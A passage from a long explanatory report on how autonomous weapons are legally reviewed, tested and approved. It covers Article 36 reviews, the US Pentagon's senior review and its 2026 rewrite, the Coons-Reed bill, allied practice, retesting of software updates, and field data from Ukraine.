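In the first step, the lawyer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, because soldiers could misuse almost any weapon. The army's plans therefore matter as much as the vendor's description. For example, a munition may be acceptable for tank battles on an empty plain but not in a town.

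The general prohibitions cover weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, and weapons likely to do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. The lawyer also checks the treaties that ban particular weapons, such as those that injure people with fragments X-rays can't detect. Apart from the ban on indiscriminate weapons, these rules mostly concern the warhead. If the munition carries a warhead that the army already uses, this step may take an afternoon.

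Distinguishing targets is harder. The vendor claims that the munition finds "tracked armoured vehicles", but some armies use tracked armoured vehicles as ambulances, which the law protects. An infrared camera may not show a red cross painted on the side, since paint and armour at the same temperature look alike. The software could mark an ambulance as a target and still meet its specification. The operator, who sees the same infrared picture, might not reject the target. The lawyer needs to ask whether the testers put an armoured ambulance in the search area. If they didn't, the trial provides no evidence on this point.

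The trial has a similar gap in its evidence about the weapon's effects. The vendor says that a munition that finds no target makes its warhead safe and ditches at a preset point. The army used dummy warheads, so the trial couldn't show how often a live warhead would stay armed after ditching and endanger civilians. The lawyer needs results from separate warhead tests.

Approving a weapon doesn't make every attack with it lawful. A commander still has to take precautions and weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. The commander makes that judgement before launching this munition, which may then search for 20 minutes. A column of refugees could enter the search area in that time. The lawyer should therefore find out the smallest search area and the shortest search time the operator can set.

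After the review, the lawyer may approve the munition, reject it or approve it with restrictions. The restrictions might allow its use only on open ground, with a working radio link and one trained operator for each munition. Soldiers have to learn the restrictions through training and orders, and the vendor can build some of them into the software.

### When reliability data are missing

No treaty sets a minimum accuracy for weapons. Armies lawfully fire unguided artillery shells, many of which land far from the aim point. A reviewing lawyer can't reject a munition just because it sometimes misses, but needs to know how often it misses and what it hits when it does.

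A report of "no wrong targets attacked" can easily mislead a lawyer who doesn't ask how many trials included a wrong target. In the earlier example, a bus was present in only 30 of the 300 trials, too few to show that the munition can tell buses from tanks well enough for use near a road.

Lawyers disagree about how much of this evidence a weapons review needs. On a narrow view, Article 36 is mainly about the weapon itself. If the army can direct it at military targets in at least some realistic circumstances, the weapon is not indiscriminate by nature, and commanders are responsible for using it properly. On a broader view, reviewers also have to test the weapon against the rules on choosing targets, because the software now does part of the work that those rules assign to people.

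The broader view is more convincing for any task that nobody will check before the attack. A gunner who can't tell whether a vehicle is a tank or an ambulance can hold fire, and the army can retrain a gunner who guesses. If software identifies the vehicle, the review may be the last time a lawyer examines how it does so. The narrower view is more reasonable for a munition that waits for an operator to approve each target, provided the operator sees enough to make a real decision.

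A lawyer who lacks data can ask for more tests, approve the munition for trials only, or restrict it to conditions in which the missing data doesn't matter. For example, an army might use it in a closed desert area without knowing how it reacts to buses. But the lawyer can't accept the vendor's assurance that it "complies with the law of war" in place of the data, because compliance depends on error rates, the surroundings and the people using it.

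### Senior review in the Pentagon

Besides the legal review, the United States requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons. The defence department created this policy in 2012 and reissued it in 2023. Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
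| Who approves | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Tests of the weapon, its controls and the training have demonstrated this |
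| Unintended attacks | The design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets | Safety and security measures are in place, along with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
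| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Formal development starts at Milestone B for the largest programmes, and for others after the preliminary design review that ends early technology work. A drone that a company developed with its own money may therefore reach the Pentagon too late for the approval required before formal development and need only the one required before fielding. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, whichever purchasing route the programme took, so a programme office can't avoid that approval by sending a few "prototypes" to a war.

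The directive gives no minimum success rate. It calls for testing to a standard that matches the possible consequences of an unintended attack, and requires the research and engineering office to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still completing missions. It does not mean the lowest possible risk, since a weapon that never fired would achieve that. The officials who sign have to decide what level is acceptable.

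According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. A human doesn't have to approve each attack, and a commander may exercise judgement by deciding where to launch a weapon and how long it may search.

Four kinds of weapon don't need senior review:

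- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships, aircraft or staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks, and select only equipment as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and select only equipment as targets
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some jammers

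The second group covers ship guns that shoot down incoming missiles, which leave no time for a person to approve each shot. The third is more open to interpretation. The Pentagon's dictionary counts ships and vehicles as equipment, so a crewed patrol boat may be an equipment target. A vendor could describe a weapon on an uncrewed boat as "defensive" even if it would sink any vessel that came too close.

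Weapons exempt from senior approval still need testing and a legal review. The Department of Defense applies its testing rules to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons regardless of how a programme buys them, but the programme doesn't have to convince three senior officials that an exempt weapon's tests were good enough.

### How a label decides whether a review happens

The hypothetical munition needs senior review when the operator can only veto, because it hunts enemy vehicles and is not used for defence. It is semi-autonomous and exempt from that review when the operator must press "approve". A vendor that wants a quick sale has a reason to sell a version that always requires approval, or to sell the munition with both settings and tell soldiers to use only the approval setting.

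Just Security notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but armed forces use them as semi-autonomous ones only because of doctrine and policy. It adds that contractors will often describe products in whatever terms win contracts. The vendor doesn't make the final decision on a weapon's category, but the programme office relies heavily on the vendor's description. If the office decides a weapon is exempt from senior review, Pentagon rules should require it to document that decision before formal development and again before fielding. A working group of government officials can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when a military service or agency asks.

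It makes sense to base the category on intended use, because many guided missiles could attack something their users never selected, and senior officials would have little time for new weapons if they had to review every such missile. The directive also forbids combatant commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that would need approval, unless they get that approval first.

That rule is hard to enforce if one menu setting changes the weapon's category. A unit whose radio links keep failing will be tempted to let its drones attack without approval. Before accepting the exemption, the programme office should ask whether the vendor has removed the autonomous mode or only hidden it, and who holds the password. Testers can then try to make the munition attack a vehicle that nobody has selected.

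If software outside the weapon finds targets and passes them to a commander, its vendor can call it decision support. The senior review covers weapon systems, so the software doesn't need senior approval, even if tired officers accept nearly all its suggestions.

### Waivers and notices to Congress

When there is an urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in senior reviews can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the review. On paper, the weapon must still meet the separate rules on testing and legal review.

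Congress has gradually demanded more information about these decisions. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) traces the requirements through three annual defence acts.

| Defence act | What the Pentagon must tell the defence committees |
| --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2024 | A briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, with the reasons |
| Fiscal 2025 | Annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received waivers |
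| Fiscal 2026 | Written notice within 30 days of a waiver, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last |

The waiver notice must be unclassified, though the Pentagon can attach a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon doesn't have to tell the committees when it extends a waiver beyond the expected date. Congress could therefore be told about a six-month waiver and never learn that it had lasted three years.

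These notices go to the committees, not to the public. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through the process. There is no public list of approvals, rejections or exemptions. Just Security found no reports that the United States has authorised any offensive fully autonomous weapon, but also no official statement directly denying it. Some projects could eventually produce such a weapon, including Project Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis.

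Outsiders can't tell from this silence whether the Pentagon has approved nothing, approved weapons in secret, or classified most products as semi-autonomous. A buyer in an allied country should therefore not assume that an American drone has passed senior review because the US military uses it. The buyer can ask the vendor or the Pentagon for the approval or exemption document.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

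On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which requires the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review its policy every year to keep up with AI. The memorandum also reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had written that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

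Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the short deadline. In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, which DefenseScoop obtained, he asked whether the Pentagon had properly analysed how changes might endanger American troops. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that a host country might then close its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy who understood this could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June.

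The Pentagon's public reply was confusing. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an unnamed official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text does not require this. If a person had to approve every attack, the Pentagon would have little need for the senior review.

Others were less worried about the rewrite. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS he expected the military to keep prioritising reliability, but thought Congress could usefully write the human role into law. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said any policy on this technology may be out of date six months later. His point supports frequent updates, but doesn't show that 90 days is enough to work out the effects of a change.

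The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may be late, or it may have issued a new text without making it public. If it has made changes, it must brief the defence committees, so some members of Congress may know more than the public does. The 2023 version is still the latest public guide to the process, but vendors should confirm with the Pentagon which rules apply to them.

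### The Coons-Reed bill

The Pentagon can easily change a directive because it is the department's own policy. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would put much of the review into law. Chris Coons and Jack Reed, who proposed it, are Democrats with senior positions on the Senate committees that fund and oversee the military.

| | 2023 directive | Coons-Reed bill |
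| --- | --- | --- |
| What it covers | Autonomous weapons, with exemptions | Autonomous weapons and other military AI, with exemptions |
| First check | Before formal development, by three officials | Before prototyping or formal development, by the under secretary for research and engineering |
| Second check | Before fielding, by three officials | Before fielding, by the same under secretary, who consults the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
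| How long approval lasts | Until the weapon or its use changes substantially | Three years |
| DOT&E's role | Approves operational test plans for major programmes and others on its oversight list | Ensures realistic testing of every system covered, whatever the purchasing route |

The bill classes a weapon as Level 1 if its failure to work as designed would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and as Level 2 if the risk would be moderate to high. Almost any armed drone would be Level 2. Other AI is Level 2 if it uses protected personal data or if its failure would severely damage the mission. But the bill requires the same verification at both levels. The only added duty is a privacy assessment for Level 2 AI.

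The bill's earlier first check would help officials verify contractors' autonomy claims. Many drone companies start working with the Pentagon through prototype contracts, and officials could ask for a test plan, a preliminary legal review and an account of the human's role before the first contract creates pressure to continue. The bill would also cover AI outside weapons, which could include the target-finding software that now avoids senior review because it is classed as decision support.

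In other respects the bill is weaker than the directive. One under secretary, who runs the Pentagon's technology development, would replace three officials with different responsibilities. The bill's exemption for defence against sudden or massed attacks drops the requirement that the weapon protect a crewed platform or a staffed base. DOT&E's new testing duty doesn't cover exempt weapons, because it applies only to systems under the bill's main policy.

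Another exemption would allow weapons that no human continuously monitors. The defence secretary would first have to review the weapon and find it safer and more reliable than verified alternatives that humans continuously supervise. The secretary would then notify the defence committees, and any one of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. The review would at least force the Pentagon to compare the weapon's measured performance with that of a supervised one.

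The under secretary could also temporarily waive the updated legal review before fielding, in response to a conflict or for a "compelling national interest". The text allows a waiver "for longer than one year", which may be a drafting error for "no longer than one year". Under the 2023 directive, the urgent waiver doesn't remove the legal review.

Coons and Reed introduced the bill on 8 June 2026. Two days later, according to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that largely followed it, with the Republican majority's agreement. The committee's draft also calls for a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would rely heavily on DOT&E, although the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

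The House of Representatives passed a different defence bill on 22 July, by 216 votes to 212. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures for identifying the humans responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping the use of force. The Senate draft is much more detailed but doesn't mention the urgent waiver, so Basumallik and colleagues think it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. They suggest Congress could let any detailed rules expire after a year or two, so it has to correct those that work badly.

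The Senate voted 50 to 46 in favour of bringing the committee's draft to the floor, short of the 60 votes such motions usually need. By 18 September, according to POGO (2026), the two chambers were about to start negotiating a joint text. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, so the Coons-Reed rules were not yet law.

### Reviews in Britain, Australia and Sweden

British military lawyers carry out Article 36 reviews at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the Ministry of Defence's in-house think tank. They advise at several points in a purchase, so that legal problems can be fixed in the design before the ministry has paid for it. The ministry published a description of the procedure in 2016 but keeps individual reviews confidential.

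The ministry's 2024 policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, applies alongside these reviews and covers AI throughout defence, including unarmed systems. Under the policy, the ministry expects teams to assess ethical, legal and safety risks and refer the most serious ones upwards. A reconnaissance drone that passes targets to artillery may therefore get scrutiny in Britain even if nobody classes it as a weapon. But a project team makes the first assessment of its own product, much as an American programme office decides whether its own weapon is exempt.

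Australia has described its practice more openly than most states. It submitted a paper on its Article 36 procedure to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018, and another on how it controls weapons in general in 2019. In the second, it describes legal review as one of a series of controls, from design and testing through training and rules of engagement to evaluation after an attack. This approach suits autonomous weapons because a lawyer can approve a munition on condition that a later control works, but it is risky if each team assumes that another has checked the software's error rate.

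Sweden has used a standing delegation for legal review of new weapons since 1974. Its members include specialists in law, medicine, military operations and weapons technology, and the military authorities must bring new weapons projects to it. If a project doesn't meet the legal requirements, the delegation can urge the authority to change the design, consider an alternative or restrict how soldiers use the weapon. An engineer on the panel can explain why 20,000 similar pictures are poor evidence, a problem that a lawyer working alone might not notice.

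Published advice mostly agrees with the Swedish approach. The ICRC guide recommends starting reviews as early as possible, involving several professions, and examining the accuracy and reliability of the weapon's aiming system. In 2017 Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute examined how new technology affects these reviews, and recommended that lawyers learn more about the technology and that states share their methods. States can share test procedures and lists of questions without revealing a weapon's weaknesses.

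Lawyers reviewing AI weapons gain most by taking part before the trials. If a lawyer asks about armoured ambulances during planning, the testers can easily add one to the search area. Answering the same question after the trials may require another trial.

### Repeating the review when software changes

The ICRC guide says that a state should review an approved weapon again if a modification changes its function. The Pentagon requires a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the original approval does not cover them. Neither rule gives a way to measure the difference.

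A full legal review of every update is impractical. A vendor that updates its munition weekly would produce about 156 versions in three years, and some would only fix a spelling mistake in a menu. Delaying an update can also lead to deaths if the update fixes a dangerous fault or helps the munition resist a new jammer.

A small software update can make a large legal difference. Suppose testers show two versions of the software 900 tractors and 100 armoured ambulances. The old version wrongly marks 18 tractors and one ambulance as targets, 19 errors in all. The new version wrongly marks nine tractors and eight ambulances, 17 in all. The vendor can truthfully report fewer errors, but the munition is now eight times as likely to mark an ambulance as a target.

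The three-year limit in the Coons-Reed bill would catch slow changes that nobody thought worth reporting. It wouldn't catch the update from version 3.3 to 3.4 unless the three years ran out soon afterwards, because the bill also treats a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon as verified, and a vendor would argue that version 3.4 is one.

The lawyer can avoid much of this argument by writing the triggers for a new review into the original approval. These could include a new type of target, a new kind of terrain, a smaller role for the operator, or an error rate above a stated limit for any protected object. Testers would run the same checks on every version, using images the vendor hasn't seen, and the lawyer would review the software again only if one of these triggers applied.

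Software that keeps learning after delivery is a more serious problem because it can change without an update. Two munitions that were identical when they left the factory may behave differently a month later, so the lawyer would be approving versions that don't exist yet. The simplest condition is to forbid learning in service, which would require the vendor to retrain the model separately and submit it for testing as a new version.

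## Checking the claim again after delivery

The triggers a lawyer writes into an approval are useful only if somebody keeps measuring the munition after soldiers have it. A trial result applies only to the software version, sensors, targets and jammers in that trial. All of these can change within weeks, so the result may go out of date even if the testers did everything right.

### Why a passed test expires

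The vendor makes some of the changes, such as updating the software, retraining the recognition model or replacing a part. Suppose the maker of the munition's infrared camera stops production, and the vendor fits a newer one with twice the resolution. A tank at 800 metres now covers four times as many pixels. The model learned from smaller, blurrier images of tanks, so it may do worse with the sharper ones.

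The enemy also changes the conditions in which the munition operates. After losing a dozen tanks, its crews will study what the munition detects and try heated decoys, different netting or a jammer on another frequency. As a result, a success rate measured in June may far overstate how well the munition performs in October.

Soldiers also find new uses for their weapons. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Operators later worked out techniques for hitting moving vehicles with it. An autonomous system can't rely on an operator's ingenuity, so testers have to find out whether it can do the new job. For instance, a ground vehicle developed for American roads might have to drive on the left in Britain, or on roads with no markings.

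### Retesting an update

In the invented trial, the mark slipped off the vehicle in 11 of 20 missions. Suppose the vendor fixes this in version 3.5 with new tracking software that keeps a record of the vehicle when a hedge hides it and predicts where it will reappear. The release note describes this as an improvement in tracking.

The testers first log any changes to the software version, the version of each model, the settings, the training data and the sensors. They also record which munitions received the update. Units far from a depot may keep using the old version for months, and without this record nobody can match a failure in the field to the software that caused it.

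Testers then work out which functions the change can affect. The release note mentions only tracking, but the munition aborts its dive when the tracking software reports that it has lost the vehicle. If the software keeps a vehicle in memory for longer, it will report the loss later, and the munition will abort later too. Testers can find such links by going through the claim table and asking what information each function uses.

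Next they rerun a fixed set of earlier tests. Engineers call these regression tests, because they look for functions that have got worse.

| Test | Version 3.4 | Version 3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark stays on the vehicle until the dive (500 recorded approaches) | 210 | 465 |
| Time to notice that the vehicle has gone (200 bench runs) | 0.5 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| Climb starts within one second, as claimed (same 200 runs) | 200 | 0 |
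| Lowest height at which the munition can lose the vehicle and still pull out | 65 metres | 110 metres |

Version 3.5 is much better at tracking a tank, but it breaks a safety claim. The munition falls 70 metres in the 1.4 seconds that version 3.5 remembers a lost target, and it needs another 40 metres to pull out. If it loses its target at 100 metres, it therefore hits whatever is there, whereas version 3.4 would climb away. The vendor might fix this by using the longer memory only before the dive, and the testers would then rerun both sets of tests.

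Totals can hide changes like this even within one function, as with the earlier update that made fewer mistakes overall but marked more ambulances. The US Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) lists differential testing among its methods, which compares the outputs of similar programs and treats disagreements as possible faults. The testers would therefore examine every picture that only one version got right.

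The testers also need fresh cases to check whether the munition still meets its claim. A vendor that runs the same regression tests before every release will eventually have software that passes them, whether or not it works elsewhere. Recent field recordings are a good source of fresh cases because they contain the enemy's latest decoys. The fixed cases are still useful for showing whether a function has got worse since the last version.

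The last decision is whether to fly. A buyer could agree the minimum for each kind of change in advance, for example:

| Change | Least testing before release |
| --- | --- |
| Wording of a menu | Automated regression tests |
| Radio software | Bench tests of the stop and reject commands; a few flights under jamming |
| Retrained recognition model | Regression tests; fresh pictures; searches with the reusable drone, with civilian vehicles in the area |
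| New camera | As above, plus dives with the munition itself |
| Permission to attack after the radio link fails | A new operational test and a new legal review |

A vendor will want most of its changes to fall in the top row. The Department of Defense recommends a design method called code isolation, which separates safety-critical software from the rest so that testers can check non-critical changes quickly. Code isolation costs more at the start and needs a modular design to work fully. The buyer should still make the vendor demonstrate the separation, because the tracking update would have looked harmless to anyone who thought of the abort as a separate function.

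### US rules on changed and learning systems

If a weapon changes after its initial operational test, the directive on autonomy in weapons requires further testing to make sure that critical safety features still work. Testers must use automated tools whenever feasible and look for new operating states. The Department of Defense defines an operating state as a variable or set of variables that reflects the system's status. For the munition, the states might be flying out, searching, waiting for a veto, diving, climbing and ditching.

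Each new or revised state needs its own additional testing, as directed by DOT&E. If an update makes the munition circle while it waits for a lost radio link to return, testers have to find out how it behaves while circling. A change in how the system moves between states can have larger consequences. For example, an update that allows the munition to go from waiting to diving while the link is down removes the operator's veto without adding a new state. Under the directive, such a change may require a new operational test of the whole system.

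Retraining the recognition model may make the munition attack tractors without changing its states or the transitions between them. The general duty to test every change still covers the retraining, but the more specific rules about states won't draw anyone's attention to it.

For AI, the manual also requires the programme manager to decide which events will trigger new testing after delivery. The test strategy must list the measures that testers will check again because of new sensors, data or threats. Test organisations must support ways to return a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode if it performs badly. They must also help detect data drift, a growing difference between the data the software receives in use and the data it learned from. If the share of uncertain detections rises from 5 to 15 per cent in a month, something has probably changed, though the figure alone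 doesn't show whether the cause is snow, a dirty lens or a new decoy.

Software that keeps learning in service is harder to govern. The Department of Defense warns that test results for such a system describe it only at the time of the test. It gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which may help in a wood but not on a ploughed field. Performance can drift in some conditions, and the system can also undergo "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning replaces nearly all of the original training. A munition that spent months over open farmland might lose its ability to recognise vehicles in a town.

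Under the manual, test plans must state when, how and how often developers train the models, including during the tests, and what retesting this requires. Neither the manual nor the directive forbids systems from learning in service. The department sees a possible advantage in such learning, because an enemy can learn to predict a system that never changes. A buyer who accepts that argument could save a copy of the software at fixed intervals, run the regression tests on it, and restore the previous copy if the results have got worse.

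### Testing after acceptance and growth curves

The 2025 guidebook predicts that future autonomous systems will need testing after the government has accepted them, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the worst failures are very rare. It recommends continuous monitoring, regular tests in realistic scenarios, and red teams that try to make the fielded system fail. This work takes staff and money for as long as the system is in service, may disrupt the units that own it, and creates a store of sensitive data to protect.

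The guidebook also recommends performance growth curves. Testers count events such as major failures, losses of control or wrong decisions, plot them over time, and fit a curve to predict when the system will be good enough. A common model, which the US Army analyst Larry Crow developed in the 1970s, assumes that the total number of failures after t missions is:

N(t) = λtᵝ

If β is below 1, the failures are becoming less frequent. Suppose crews intervened 40 times in the first 100 missions and 80 times in the first 400. Four times as many missions produced twice as many interventions, so β is 0.5 and λ is 4. The current rate is the slope of the curve, λβtᵝ⁻¹, which at 400 missions is one intervention per ten missions. The rate halves each time the number of missions quadruples. If a commander needs a rate of one intervention per 100 missions, the munition will reach it after 40,000 missions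 if the curve holds. A vendor who showed only the early part of the curve could make that rate look much closer.

The prediction assumes that the vendor will keep fixing faults as effectively as before. The Department of Defense cautions that most such models ignore changes in the environment, and that simple ones may not suit complex systems. A new jammer can suddenly raise the intervention rate. The curve can also improve even if the munition has not, because crews have stopped flying it near hedgerows.

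### Checking a claim with field data

A war or a large exercise can produce more missions in a week than a trial does in a year. Four kinds of record can help check a claim.

| Record | What it can check | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mission log | Software version, flight path, marks and commands | Munitions that stopped transmitting |
| Strike video | Whether the munition hit something, and what | Failed launches; who or what was steering |
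| Intervention count | How much help the crew gave | Missions flown by hand from the start |
| Incident reports | Wrong targets, boundary crossings, failed stop commands | Events that nobody noticed or wanted to report |

Missing logs are the most serious problem for a munition that destroys itself. Suppose an army launches 1,000 munitions and receives complete logs from 700, which show 560 hits, a success rate of 80 per cent. If the other 300 all missed, the true rate is 56 per cent, and if they all hit, it is 86 per cent. The true rate is probably closer to 56 per cent, because a jammer that blocks the log may also spoil the attack. The army can at least count launches accurately, without relying on radio messages, by tracking the serial numbers issued and returned.

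Crews are also more likely to report a hit than a failure, especially if hits earn them equipment or praise. An army can reduce this bias by giving crews as much credit for a complete report of a failed launch as for a hit, and by keeping fault reports out of disciplinary files. It can also pick missions at random and have someone outside the unit check the full recordings. The reviewer should check apparent successes too, because if the software mistook a tractor for a tank, the log will record an attack on a tank.

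The missions are not a random sample, because soldiers use a weapon where they expect it to work. Suppose the munition succeeds in 90 per cent of missions over open ground and 50 per cent among hedgerows. If crews fly half their missions in each, the overall rate is 70 per cent. Once they learn to fly nine missions in ten over open ground, the overall rate rises to 86 per cent even though the munition has not improved. Analysts should therefore compare results within each condition. To compare two approved versions, an army can randomly choose which one to load into each crate of munitions. Crews still choose their missions, but neither version gets more of the easier ones except by chance.

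### Combat records in Ukrainian purchasing

Ukraine has gone further than any other country in linking such records to purchasing. Troops upload videos of their strikes to DELTA, the military's battlefield management system, and specialists at Brave1, the government's defence technology organisation, verify them. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reported about 105,800 recorded drone hits in January and 257,264 in October. In November the defence ministry put the total for the year at more than two million. Commanders and engineers use the records to learn what works, and Ukraine is offering them to allies that want to develop weapons and AI.

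Units earn points for these strikes and spend them at Brave1 Market, an online store. By November, National Guard units had earned more than 1.7 million points worth $195 million, or about $115 a point (Ukrinform, *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати*, 2026). Soldiers across the armed forces ordered more than 590,000 drones there in the first nine months of the year (Ukrinform, *Військові цьогоріч замовили понад 590 тисяч дронів на Brave1 Market*, 2026).

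Units can also order through DOT-Chain Defence, an online arms store. *Fifteen months ago, Ukraine’s online arms store for front-line units didn’t exist* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that more than 500 combat units use the store, and that it delivers one in five of the drones bought by the state's Defence Procurement Agency. A November article by Mukhina reported that front-line units had ordered more than $2 billion of equipment from the store, which had 1,800 items, and that goods in stock arrived in about eight days. A company whose drones stop working against a new jammer can therefore lose customers within weeks, far sooner than an official trial could reveal the problem.

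Soldiers can also review products on Brave1 Market, but the ratings don't appear to be public, so it is unclear how much they influence orders.

The published figures can't confirm an autonomy claim because they don't separate hits by drones that found or followed a target themselves from hits by drones that a pilot steered all the way. They also omit the number of launches, so the rise in hits between January and October may reflect more drones rather than better ones. Dividing hits by drones ordered wouldn't give a reliable hit rate, because units get drones from several sources and use some of them for reconnaissance. A hit also doesn't mean the target was destroyed.

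Ukraine could make the records much more informative by adding the software version and the control mode when the drone marked its target and during the last seconds of flight. The drone's telemetry could supply both, since a pilot has little time to fill in forms. Having people outside Brave1 check a sample of the verified strikes would also help, because one of Brave1's jobs is to support the manufacturers.

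### Weekly releases and slow tests

If a vendor releases software every week and an operational test takes three months, the test report will describe a version about 13 releases old. Freezing the software during the test would keep the report accurate, but soldiers might spend that time with a munition that the enemy has learned to jam. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether the Pentagon's route for buying software can keep pace with AI systems whose data and models keep changing. The Pentagon conceded in a 2025 guidebook that its policy did not always support continuous testing, and that contracts might not fund it.

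The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, moves policy towards continuous testing. It directs DOT&E to have testers work within the automated systems that build, check and release software. Testers must plan tests early, observe development, and accept validated automated tests, performance data and telemetry from operations as evidence if these are realistic enough. The research and engineering office must establish ways to check models against operational data, including safety-critical behaviour where that applies. The instruction covers programmes of any value, but not software still funded as research or prototyping. A prototype drone may therefore fall outside it until the Pentagon buys the drone or sends it on operations.

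The instruction also covers code written by AI. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Teams must keep a record of the models, versions and important datasets they used. They must check that an AI capability meets its performance benchmarks before deploying it, and keep monitoring those benchmarks in operation. Human review is a sensible safeguard, but a reviewer who read only the tracking code in version 3.5 might well have approved it.

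Accepting telemetry as evidence makes sense, because no test range can reproduce a real enemy. But telemetry has the same biases as other field data, and officials in a hurry will be tempted to treat 700 good logs as proof and ignore 300 missing ones. Automated tests written by the vendor have a similar weakness, because its engineers will test only for the faults they have thought of.

The buyer can reduce the conflict by testing each function on its own schedule. If a bench can send a stop command every five seconds, the 2,995 commands needed to support a rate of 99.9 per cent take just over four hours, so testers can repeat them for every weekly version. They can run thousands of stored pictures overnight. Flights against moving vehicles take weeks, so the buyer might accept changes to the attack software only once a quarter, with an emergency route for urgent fixes. An expiry date, such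 as the three years in the Coons-Reed bill, would then be only a backstop.

The vendor can also run a new version of the software in the background. The old version flies the munition while the new one receives the same pictures and records what it would have done. This shows where their outputs differ without letting the new version attack anything, but it needs spare computing power, which a small munition may not have.

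A staged release is simpler, with one unit receiving the update first while the others wait for its results. This works well for common faults but poorly for rare ones. If an update causes a wrong attack in one launch out of 1,000, there is only an 18 per cent chance that one will occur in the first unit's 200 launches.

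## Cases where claims and performance differed

Outsiders usually learn from leaked test reports or from soldiers talking to journalists that a military product did less than its maker promised. These accounts are short and mix very different events. If a drone crashes because a rotor failed, a buyer learns nothing about whether its software can recognise a tank.

### Sorting the causes of a failure

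In an autonomy failure, the machine works and has the information it needs, but its software misreads the scene or makes a bad decision. A useful check is whether a competent person with the same camera picture and working controls would have succeeded. In a communications failure, the machine loses its control link or satellite navigation, or stops receiving messages from another computer. Mechanical failures involve engines, rotors, batteries and launchers. In a training failure, people set the system up badly or send it the wrong command.

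Whether a failure disproves a vendor's claim depends on what the vendor claimed as well as on the cause. If a jammer cuts the link to a drone sold as remotely piloted, the drone has a communications problem. The same event counts against the vendor's autonomy claim if the vendor advertised that the drone would finish its mission without a link. Many public cases also have more than one cause, or no established cause.

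### Altius in Ukraine

Anduril's Altius is a family of winged drones that can launch from the ground, a ship or an aircraft and carry cameras or a warhead. Anduril has described it as battle-ready. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* quotes the company's founder, Palmer Luckey, as saying in March 2025 that Altius drones had "taken out hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets".

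Two people told Reuters that Anduril initially sent about 100 of the drones to Ukraine in 2023. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that soldiers of Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had seen some crash or miss, and had stopped using them in 2024. Ukraine's armed forces declined to discuss the drones' performance with Reuters, citing secrecy laws. Nobody appears to have published a count of launches and hits.

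The closest figure to a hit rate comes from Anduril itself, in a blog post summarised by Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company conceded that Altius and another of its drones, Ghost, struggled early in the war, and said that intense electronic warfare left "many drones" with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15 per cent. DroneXL (2026) treats this as the hit rate of Altius, but the wording could also describe drones in general.

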